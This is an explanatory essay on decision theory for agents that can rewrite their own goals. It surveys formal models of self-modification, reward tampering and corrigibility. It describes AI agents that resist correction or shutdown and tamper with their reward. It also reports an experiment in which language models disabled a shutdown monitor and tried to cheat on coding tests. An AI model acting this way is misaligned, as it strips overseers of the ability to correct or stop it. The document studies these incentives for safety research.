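# Utility maximisation for agents that can rewrite their own utility functions

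## Expected utility and minds that can change what they want

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Under the orthodox version, expected utility theory, a rational agent weights how much it wants each possible result of an act by how likely that result is, adds these values up, and picks an act with the highest total. For most of the theory's history, its users treated the agent's wants as fixed. But people's wants change, and sometimes people cause the change themselves by entering a profession that will reshape their values, having a child, or meditating until an old ambition fades. A computer program able to edit its own code could in principle change its goals more directly. In all these cases, the act changes the wants the agent would have used to judge it, and expected utility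 theory has no rule for choosing between the old wants and the new ones.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The theory starts from preference, which is a comparison between two options. Someone who wants to hike more than to watch a film prefers hiking, and someone who wants both equally is indifferent. Theorists usually require preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, illustrate transitivity with a listener who prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees, and who should therefore prefer Bowie to the Bee Gees. If preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, we can rank the options from worst to best and give each a number so that the more preferred option always has the higher number. A utility function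 is such an assignment of numbers.

Numbers that only rank outcomes are not enough for risky choices, which also depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the standard remedy with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1, we find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

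John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put this method on a firm footing in 1944 by proving that a utility function of this richer kind exists whenever an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, never reverses the agent's order between them.

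The resulting utility scale has no natural zero or unit. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew compares it to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit represent equally well. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. We can therefore meaningfully say that the gap in utility between two outcomes is twice the gap between two others, but not that an agent values one outcome four times as much as another.

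With probabilities and utilities in hand, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s* supposing it performs *a*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. The rule is to choose an act that maximises this sum.

Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts her chance of acceptance at 0.4. Applying and being accepted has utility 20, applying and being rejected has utility −10 because the effort is wasted, and not applying has utility 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is greater than 0, so she should apply. If her chance of acceptance were below one third, the expected utility of applying would be negative and she should not apply.

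### What the numbers measure

Economists once largely agreed that people decide in pursuit of pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean the amount of pleasure, a meaning that still causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the decline of this view to criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909, after which economists explained much of decision-making by preference instead. In the modern sense, a utility function ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, on whatever grounds. A father may care a great deal about his daughter's health in the decades after his own death. If she stays healthy, his preference will be satisfied even though he will feel no pleasure from it.

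Utility measures how strongly an agent wants something compared with other things, and is not a further good that the agent pursues. The reference page *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream because it wants the ice cream, not the utility assigned to it.

Confusing the two senses of utility creates false puzzles. In the modern sense, an agent gains nothing by rewriting its utility function to assign a million to every outcome. The new function describes an agent with no preference between any two outcomes, as would a function that assigned zero to every outcome. A woman who wants her daughter to be healthy doesn't make her daughter healthy by changing these numbers. The rewrite would be the obvious best move if utility were instead a quantity that rational agents try to accumulate.

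One difficulty is that some agents care about their own pleasure, among other things, and pleasure is an actual event that a change of mind might produce. Changing what they enjoy can be worthwhile by the standards they already hold. So whether an agent should change its wants depends on the kind of change.

### Three ways of coming to want something else

Preference changes caused by new beliefs are the easiest for expected utility theory to handle. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone choosing between two lottery tickets, one in the left hand and one in the right. He is indifferent until he learns that the left ticket is the winner, and then he prefers it. He wanted a winning ticket all along, so only the probabilities in the formula have changed.

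His preference for the left ticket is derived because it rests on a further preference (for winning) and a belief (that this ticket wins). A fundamental preference rests on no further preference. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that some preferences must be fundamental, because a finite brain cannot store an endless chain of them and a chain that loops back on itself justifies nothing. They also appeal to ordinary talk, using the example of Rory, who prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Happy childhood hours with a second-hand *Pippi Longstocking* may have caused that preference, but she does not hold it for the sake of anything else.

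A change in what gives a person pleasure is a different case. Pettigrew imagines a friend who offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate on Mondays, but prefers the chocolate on Fridays, so he should clearly order the chocolate. He values the pleasure of the taste equally on both days, and only the flavour that gives him more of it changes. He compares this to a shift in exchange rates that makes ten dollars buy more than ten pounds, while the owner cares about purchasing power as much as before. He also recalls his brother, who hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The joke works because the brother avoided broccoli for its taste, which he would no longer dislike by the time he ate any.

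The hard cases involve fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli define a fundamental preference change as one in which at least one fundamental preference alters, appears or disappears. Information can cause such a change. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter reporting the death of someone she loves and afterwards has no wish for company. She learned a fact from the letter, as with the news about the lottery ticket, but this fact changed what she wants without giving her any reason to think parties are worse at providing what she used to want from them. In the formula, this kind of change alters U. Suppose the student came to mind a wasted application twice as much, so that its utility fell from −10 to −20. The expected utility of applying would then be 8 − 12 = −4, and she should not apply, even though her odds have not changed.

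The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 to treat fundamental preferences as fixed and the same for everybody. On their account, a heroin addict has always wanted a commodity they call "euphoria". The more euphoria he consumes, the more heroin he later needs to produce the same amount. Because he wants almost as much euphoria even when it is harder to produce, he takes more and more heroin. Likewise, someone who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s wanted social distinction then and still wants it, but different clothes now confer it.

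Strohmaier and Messerli give two reasons to doubt that every apparent change of preference can be explained away as easily as the sorbet. First, heroin acts on the nervous system, which is where a person's preferences reside if they are mental states, so it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference intact. The same goes for growing up and for pregnancy. Second, fixed preferences appeal mainly because they are simple, but to keep them fixed Stigler and Becker have to add hidden commodities and special assumptions about demand, which can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. These objections seem fair. Stigler and Becker showed that one can often build a model with stable preferences, but not that the model is true of the addict. Their warning against assuming a change of preference whenever behaviour is puzzling is still useful, and Strohmaier and Messerli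 endorse it.

Redescription faces a further problem when a person's values change, rather than her taste in food. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction. She knows that police work would lead her to value conformity much more, and that the job would then suit her. The ice-cream eater valued the pleasure of taste all along, but the most natural candidate for what Aneri has valued all along is something like "getting what I endorse", and what she endorses is exactly what changes. This still yields a rule, which is to judge each moment of her life by what she endorses at that moment. But the rule is one disputable answer to the question of whose standards count, and its defenders have to argue for it.

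### Which ranking should decide?

*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a discussion of Paul's philosophical work on experiences that change the people who have them, describes the general problem using an agent who knows that its utilities will be different in two hours. The agent could evaluate its options with its current utility function or its future one, and standard decision theory "gives no advice" on which to use. The problem is more pressing when the choice itself causes the change, as with the decision to become a parent, the example in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021).

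A simple case shows the conflict. You rank three outcomes: A is best, C is next and B is worst. You can take C now, or turn it down and choose between A and B later. But you know that if you turn C down, something outside your control will reverse your ranking before you choose, putting B first and A last. You will then pick B. Your real options today are therefore C and B, and you can get either with certainty.

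One answer is that you should take C, because whether a choice is rational depends on the preferences of the person making it, and you prefer C to B. You will be pleased with B later, but only because you will then have preferences that you don't share now. Supporters of this answer can point out that almost nobody would accept a large sum of money in return for the ruin of their family, even if the offer included a pill that guaranteed they would no longer mind.

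The opposing answer is that you should wait, because your later preferences will be as much yours as your present ones are. Waiting leaves you with your first choice, while taking C leaves you with your second. For example, someone who likes apples best, then chocolate, then bananas can either have chocolate now or take a pill that makes bananas delicious and then be given a banana. Taking the pill seems sensible.

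The two examples suggest opposite conclusions because they involve different kinds of change. The snacker wants a pleasant taste both before and after taking the pill, so the pill changes only the source of the pleasure, as the passage from Monday to Friday does. The person who refuses the money cares about the family itself, not about avoiding regret. The case of A, B and C, as described, could resemble either example. If the ranking reflects enjoyment, waiting is attractive even by your present preferences, and the description is misleading because you are really ranking amounts of enjoyment. If the ranking is fundamental, the conflict is real and the snack example is no guide to it.

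Homer's story of Ulysses and the sirens is an early example of the problem. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home freely. His second choice is to sail home tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the sirens' island for ever. He foresees that if he hears the song unbound he will want to stay, so he has the crew tie him up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to deny that this is wise, given his preferences. The story seems to support taking C, but partly because most readers regard the song as a trick played on Ulysses' mind. Pettigrew, who describes his long indecision about adopting a child, has watched friends become parents and come to rank time with their child above time with their friends, the reverse of his own ranking. Few people would think a prospective parent ought to be restrained in advance to prevent that change.

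Some philosophers would reply that no conflict exists, because your present utilities already reflect everything you care about, including any concern for what you will want later. Pettigrew grants this reply to anyone who thinks that an agent's overall preferences are more basic than its utilities, which merely summarise them. He holds instead that values are real states of mind, that they are more basic than preferences between acts, and that they differ from one time to another. He therefore separates an agent's local utilities, which record what it values at a particular time, from the utilities it should use in deciding. This leaves open how the decision utilities should depend on the local ones, and copying the present local utilities is only one option.

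### The novelist and the retreat

A slightly fuller example, with invented numbers, includes both probabilities and a change of utility function. A novelist can keep working on her book or go on a long meditation retreat. Her present utility function assigns 10 to a finished book, 2 to a calm mind, 12 to both and 0 to neither. If she stays, she has a 0.6 chance of finishing the book and no chance of calm. If she goes, she is certain to become calm, but her chance of finishing the book falls to 0.1. By her present function, the expected utility of staying is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and that of the retreat is 0.1 × 10 + 2 = 3.

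The retreat would also change her. Afterwards she would rate every outcome 9, whether or not the book ever appeared.

| | Chance of finished book | Calm | Expected utility by her present function | Her own rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at work | 0.6 | None | 6 | 10 with the book, 0 without |
| Go on retreat | 0.1 | Certain | 3 | 9 in every case |

The change in the example is fundamental by stipulation. She would stop preferring a world with the book in it to a world without it, even though she had not discovered that the book was bad or that finishing it would bring her less pleasure than she had supposed. Whether meditation does this to real people is a separate empirical question. The example also depends on the assumption that the 9 is on the same scale as the 10 and the 2. Otherwise nobody could compare the 9 with the 6, because a function that is always 9 represents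 the same preferences as one that is always 0.

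## A formal model of agents that can replace their utility function

The novelist decides once and her ratings then stay fixed, but an agent that can rewrite its goals at any moment faces a series of linked decisions, because the goals it adopts today will determine what it does tomorrow and which goals it adopts next. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model of such an agent and proved how three versions of it would behave. They were testing a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goals, since its later versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still pursue it. They found that the argument works for an agent that plans in one particular way but fails for two others that a designer could easily build by mistake.

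### Actions that also choose the next goals

At each time step in the model, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is whatever the world sends back, such as a sight or a score. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. The agent has a belief, which gives the probability of every possible next percept, and a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each history. Its utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1.

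The future has no last step, so the model gives later steps less weight. It multiplies the utility of a step *k* steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 90% as much as this one and the step after that for 81%. If every step has the maximum utility of 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10, which is the most any future can be worth.

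The model so far describes a standard agent, which can affect only the world. Everitt and colleagues add self-modification by splitting each action into two parts: an ordinary world action, such as moving a knight, and the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent can keep its current utility function by choosing it again. At the next step, the agent does whatever is best according to the function it chose, and again chooses a function for the step after.

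In a variant of the model, the agent installs a new policy directly. This gives it hardly any extra power, because every policy is the best one for some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that can freely choose its utility function can therefore already produce any later behaviour. The set of policies the agent chooses from can't contain every possible policy, because a policy is itself a rule for choosing from that set, and there are always more such rules than members of the set. So Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose only among policies that have names, as computer programs do.

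### Three ways to score a future

When an agent can change its utility function, "maximise expected utility" doesn't fully specify what it should do. We also have to specify which utility function scores future steps and which policy the agent expects to follow in them.

Let u₁ be the agent's present function and u₂, u₃ and so on the functions in force at later steps. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the history up to the end of each step, leaving out any record of self-modification. An agent choosing at step 1 can then rank its options in three ways:

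- Hedonistic: the expected value of u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …
- Ignorant: the expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, on the forecast that the present policy will pick every later action
- Realistic: the same sum as for the ignorant agent, on the forecast that the policies it actually installs will pick the later actions

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Attitude to changing its function | Main danger |
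|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have installed by the end of that step, which is a form of the later-satisfaction rule. Its name is a little misleading, since the definition doesn't involve pleasure. The realistic agent follows the present-goal rule and forecasts its own behaviour correctly. The ignorant agent follows the same rule, but its forecast doesn't account for how changing its goals will change its actions. This might happen because its designers pictured it as outside the world it acts on. It could also happen to an agent that knows it can modify itself, if the formula it uses to rank its options leaves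 out that knowledge.

In the novelist's case, a hedonistic agent scores each option by the ratings she would have afterwards. She goes on the retreat because it scores 9 and staying at work scores 6. A realistic agent scores the options by her present ratings and stays at work.

### The chess player

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designers hope that it will look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1.

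As an invented example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the agent earns 0.5 a step on average while it plays properly. After the rewrite it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose its play then earns only 0.05 a step. In the model, the agent can make one last good move in the same step as the rewrite.

| Agent | Score for playing on | Score for rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
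| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function, and the realistic agent keeps playing chess. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to play good chess either way. If it happens to pick the rewrite, it will get 0.95 by its original utility function instead of the 5 it expected. If the rewrite command had used up a turn and earned nothing, the realistic agent's score for rewriting would drop to 0.45.

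There is some reason to doubt the hedonistic agent's score of 10, because it treats numbers from different utility functions as amounts of one quantity. All constant functions describe the same indifference between outcomes, yet hedonistic scoring ranks a constant 1 as the best possible function to install and a constant 0 as the worst. In the model all the functions run from 0 to 1, so their values can be added, but the shared range doesn't make the sum meaningful. The realistic agent avoids this problem because it adds up numbers from a single function.

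### Why the theorems hold

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. In Theorem 14, they show that a policy is optimal for the hedonistic agent if it installs the constant function 1 at every step, whatever else it does in the world. The agent can score at most 1 per step, so no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy achieves that value. The change would benefit any hedonistic agent that was not already certain of scoring 1 at every step. Afterwards, the agent might care only about staying in existence with its new function intact, and could be hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues allow that it might equally not mind being shut down, and they leave open what determines which.

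Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one point. The agent calculates value as if its present policy will keep choosing actions, so the choice of successor has no effect on the forecast. The beliefs and utilities in the model do not depend on which modifications the agent has made either, so each term in one policy's sum equals the corresponding term in the other's. An ignorant agent may therefore keep a good policy forever or replace it with a disastrous one, and its ranking of options gives it no reason to do either.

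Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal by realistic scoring, then at every later step its action is as good by u₁ as the one its first policy would have taken, whatever it has perceived and whatever successors it has installed. Everitt and colleagues prove this by induction. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to and including some step, but its action there installs a successor that would act badly by u₁ after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, the bad response lowers the expected utility of installing that successor. Keeping the first policy would have scored strictly higher, so the agent's action was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore act well too, and the argument repeats for the next step.

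The theorem allows harmless changes. A realistic agent might halve all its utilities, which would not change its choices, or replace its program with a faster one that behaves the same way. It might also install a policy with absurd instructions for situations that can never arise, because the guarantee covers only histories the agent can reach.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar proposition. At each step, his agent's program returns an action and the program to run next, and it ranks these pairs by its present utility function. If switching programs were strictly better, the new program would have to do better than the old one after at least one possible observation. But the old program already picks the best available pair after that observation, so the new program cannot do better. Hibbard concluded that the agent never switches. He noted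 that this agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function.

Much of Hibbard's result depends on how the agent breaks ties. He assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, which is reasonable because there is otherwise no point in changing. Everitt and colleagues point out that his conclusion then also holds for ignorant agents, which see every modification as a tie and so never make one. An ignorant agent that broke ties at random would soon make harmful modifications. Theorem 16 shows that every optimal policy is safe however the agent breaks ties, whereas Hibbard shows only that a safe optimal policy exists.

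The agent can still learn under both results. Hibbard explains that an agent can't judge a better model of the world by looking ahead with its present, worse one. It improves its predictions by looking back over its history, which is built into the framework from the start. A realistic agent that learns which lottery ticket is the winner will still come to prefer that ticket, because it protects only its fundamental preferences.

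### How much the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the utility it achieves according to u₁, its original function. They acknowledge that this makes it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since such agents maximise exactly that. This limits what the theorems can contribute to the argument over whose standards should count. The theorems show that an agent that judges by its present goals will in effect keep them, and that one that judges by later satisfaction can get it very easily. A defender of the later-satisfaction rule could accept all three theorems and deny that u₁ was the right measure of performance.

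*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, classes such results as conditional. The conditions are strong, since the agent must optimise perfectly and know what each available modification would do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the assumption about knowledge an important next step, and it matters a good deal for people, who seldom know in advance how parenthood or a long retreat will change them.

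A third condition, modification-independence, requires two histories with the same world actions and percepts to have the same utility, whatever goals the agent had during them. The agent's beliefs must likewise not depend on modifications. Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that designers needn't build in a penalty for self-modification, which would be hard to do well because some modifications are useful. But the condition excludes any agent that cares about its own state of mind. A woman might want to be calm and expect that giving up an ambition will calm her. If calm is a fact about her goals and feelings, no utility function in the model can assign value to it. If calm reaches her as a percept, her utility function can assign value to it, but her beliefs must treat that percept as unaffected by whether she gave up the ambition. In both cases, the model leaves her without her reason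 for giving it up.

The model also lets an agent combine any world action with any successor function. In the model, a realistic novelist could go on the retreat, enjoy the calm and keep her ambition. If she can only have the calm by losing the ambition, the model can't represent her choice, and the exchange might well be worth making by her present preferences. Theorem 16 therefore doesn't imply that a rational person would never give up a fundamental preference.

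Other people can also give an agent a reason to change her utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a machine with general intelligence might alter its utility function to become better at bargaining, promising, threatening or resisting blackmail, provided that others can partly observe the function. For example, a blackmailer has little reason to target someone who visibly places no value on what he threatens, so an agent could serve her present goals by becoming such a person. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the blackmailer reacts to her modification and the percepts she receives therefore depend on it.

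The same holds for a thought experiment in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* (2020). An agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. The reward exceeds anything it could otherwise obtain, so a utility maximiser accepts. If it is wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little and cannot recover.

### Deceiving oneself without changing one's goals

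A realistic chess player won't change its utility function, u₁, but u₁ is the latest reward, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent interfering with the reward itself. It could hack the chess program to report a win after every move, which would give it very high utility according to u₁.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this possibility with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent program its own observations. They argue that three of the four agents they considered will use the box. The agent that seeks reward sets its reward to the maximum, the one with a fixed goal feeds itself the observations that count as success, and the one that seeks correct predictions gives itself something easy to predict. Only the fourth, which seeks new knowledge, has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations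 it wrote itself.

The paper also derives a threshold for the reward seeker. If the agent's average reward without the box is *r*, it will use the box at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing passes 1/(2 − *r*). The chess player averages 0.5, so it would use the box at the latest when it became more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the only other program the agent could become is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. With the box, the reward seeker already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original program. This behaviour preserves the agent's goal, but it is of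 no use to anyone who wanted the agent to do something in the world. Ring and Orseau do not fully prove all their claims, but the argument in this case is easy to follow.

Later work by Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two co-authors, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), uses causal diagrams to work out when a reward-driven agent has an incentive to tamper with the process that produces its reward. In one of the designs that remove this incentive, the agent judges future events by its current reward function. This applies the idea behind the realistic agent to systems that learn from rewards.

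### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent optimises perfectly or knows everything relevant. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the model of Everitt and colleagues and asked what happens when an agent falls slightly short of this ideal. They examined four kinds of imperfection and calculated the most utility an agent could lose from each, counting from its current step. These worst-case figures don't show how much such an agent would usually lose.

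The most worrying kind is imperfect choice. If the agent's plan can fall short of the best available one by ε, its later versions may lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*, up to all the value available. This happens because of discounting. Seen from the first step, a loss at step *t* is multiplied by γᵗ⁻¹, so a disaster that is far enough away counts as a small mistake, and the agent may install successors that lead to it.

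An example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 shows how fast this happens. One action always gives utility 1 and another always gives 0. The agent installs a chain of successors that take the good action for 44 steps and the bad one from then on. Measured from the first step, this plan loses 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097 out of a possible 10, which is within the permitted error. From step 45, the agent loses all the utility it could still get. With heavier discounting, the decline would come sooner.

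Anyone who cares only about discounted utility from the first step can ignore this, since the loss by that measure never exceeds ε. But it matters to people who will still be around at step 45, or who used a discount factor only because long-run planning was too hard to compute. The bound is also an average over what the agent might perceive, so after a sufficiently improbable percept, a successor could lose nearly all the remaining utility at once without pushing the expected loss above ε.

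Tětek and colleagues contrast this decline with an agent that makes errors of the same size but can't modify itself, and so never loses more than ε. The second agent stays within ε if its policy is nearly optimal after every history, as their informal definition requires. But a fixed policy that was nearly optimal only when viewed from the first step could also contain a plan to behave badly from step 45, and it would decline in the same way. Self-modification removes the assurance that the agent's later choices will meet the same standard as its first.

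The other three kinds of imperfection concern what the agent knows, and Tětek and colleagues assume that it chooses perfectly given its faulty knowledge. If its utility function differs from the correct one by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. The factor of 2 appears because the agent may both overrate the option it takes and underrate the one it should have taken.

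An agent may instead have the wrong probabilities. If its probability for any set of possible next percepts is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same figures as before, this bound is about 1.65 out of 10. It is several times larger than the bound for an equal error in the utility function, because forecasting errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead.

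Finally, the agent may be too impatient. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It must choose between seven steps of full utility followed by none, and seven steps of no utility followed by full utility forever. The agent values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the first, although their values under the correct discount factor are 6.8 and 93.2.

None of these three losses grows as the agent keeps modifying itself. An agent with faulty knowledge always chooses what it believes is best, so it never chooses a successor it believes is worse, and the ability to self-modify does not add to its loss. The impatient agent's loss can be enormous even though it is constant. When an agent has faulty knowledge and also chooses imperfectly, the loss does grow with self-modification.

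When ε is zero, the theorem on imperfect choice reduces to Theorem 16, with a small correction. Tětek and colleagues say the result holds only "almost surely" (with probability 1) and that a counterexample to the stronger statement is easy to find. The difference matters only for an agent that assigns some percept zero probability and so expects to lose nothing by preparing badly for it. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a belief excludes such agents.

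Tětek and colleagues doubt that being aware of its own fallibility would make an agent in their model more reluctant to tamper with itself, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is as liable to error as the rest of its reasoning.

### When the present goals are the mistake

If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist, for the same reason that it refuses to rewrite itself. This is a serious drawback, and Everitt and colleagues add two related problems. An agent that learns what people value by gradually changing its utility function has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. And if designers make an agent try unfamiliar actions even when this lowers expected utility, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops.

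*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) extends the theory to goal changes that come from outside the agent. It models the agent's goal as part of the state of the world, which the agent's actions and other people can alter. Like the realistic agent, this agent ranks actions by its current goal, taking into account that if its goal changes, it will pursue the new one. The main theorem covers "basic" goals, which assign no value to the goals themselves and so resemble the modification-independent functions of the earlier model.

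He illustrates the difficulty with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. The agent must pass a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. By default, the agent walks straight to the target and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it waits on the tile to trigger a request.

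Hudson's remedy is to let the agent refuse updates without penalty and give it a new goal. The new goal scores each action by its expected value under the old goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it actually does. Accepting and refusing then score the same, so a small bonus for accepting breaks the tie. The agent walks straight to the target and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that, until someone requests an update, the agent does as well by the old goal as before, provided that its goal doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. The new score leaves out the consequences of an authorised update, just as ignorant scoring leaves out those of a rewrite. Both leave the agent indifferent to the change, but here the designers use the bonus to make it accept.

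The agent also receives its score after it selects an action but before it carries the action out. Tampering with its goal would therefore come too late to raise the score, and Hudson proves that this timing removes the incentive to tamper.

He also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models had to pass coding tests that were impossible to pass without cheating, and they were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they were free to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the original goal and 1% of the time under the new one. They tried to cheat about as often under both goals, so the new goal made them accept shutdown without making them honest. The experiment is evidence about how models follow a goal described to them, which is weaker than evidence about agents that actually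 have that goal.

Other recent work studies modifications that leave the goal unchanged but damage the agent's ability to learn. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Such an edit may improve the agent's fit to the data it has seen but enlarge the range of models it can adopt so much that no finite amount of data guarantees that what it learns will hold for new cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes that an agent damaged in this way may perform well for a while yet respond less and less to correction. These agents don't refute Theorem 16, because a realistic agent would count the later losses against the edit. But it would have to foresee those losses, which may be hard for an agent that is about to impair its own learning.

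*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. The researchers gave coding agents instruction files containing short statements of values, one of which urged bold changes over safe adjustments, and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. In the main runs the researchers restored the original statement before every session, and agents with different values produced different programs and different scores. In a further test the agents could revise their own statements. The gap in performance then narrowed, because the values that had performed best did worse and those that had performed worst did better. An agent that judged every revision by its present values would have had little reason to let them drift. But a language model also has dispositions from its training, and the revisions may reflect those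 dispositions more than any judgement about which values to keep.

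## The view that present goals should judge any change

The present-goal rule, which realistic agents follow, tells an agent to judge every option by the goals it has now, even an option that would change those goals. We can also offer the rule to people as advice. Under this rule, the novelist should keep working, because by her present goals working scores 6 and going on the retreat scores 3. The 9 she would give her life after the retreat does not count.

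The rule doesn't penalise the loss of her ambition in itself. The loss matters only because she is unlikely to finish a book she no longer cares about, and the 0.1 chance of finishing already reflects that. If she valued calm at 6 instead of 2, the retreat would score 0.1 × 10 + 6 = 7, and she ought to go even if she knew she would lose her ambition. The rule therefore allows a change of goals when the choice that leads to it scores best by her present goals.

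### Why an agent would keep its goals

Suppose a machine cares only about how many paperclips exist and is considering caring about thumbtacks instead. It expects 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal, and 5,000 thumbtacks but no paperclips if it switches. Miller and colleagues point out that the machine needs some criterion for comparing the two goals, and that its criterion is paperclips because it has not switched yet. It therefore compares 1,000 with 0 and keeps its goal. It gives the thumbtacks no weight, even though it would have valued them highly after switching.

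Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, built this reasoning into a design. One routine in his program interacts with the world, and another searches for proofs about the program's own code. The second routine looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than carrying on. Carrying on includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better replacement isn't worthwhile. The program can even rewrite its utility function if it proves that the change has higher utility under the old one.

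One objection is that a harmless first rewrite might lead to destructive later ones. Schmidhuber replies that the proof has to take into account all the later rewrites that the first makes possible. Because it relies on proof, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. It also does not preserve its intelligence for its own sake. If the environment rewards the endless repetition of one simple action, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that looks for proofs.

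Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the claim from this one design to almost all advanced systems. In his talk presenting the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that a change to a system's software affects everything it does from then on. A faster algorithm helps forever, but a slightly altered goal does damage forever, by the system's present standards. He imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing their own code, and to spell out any goals that their designers left implicit.

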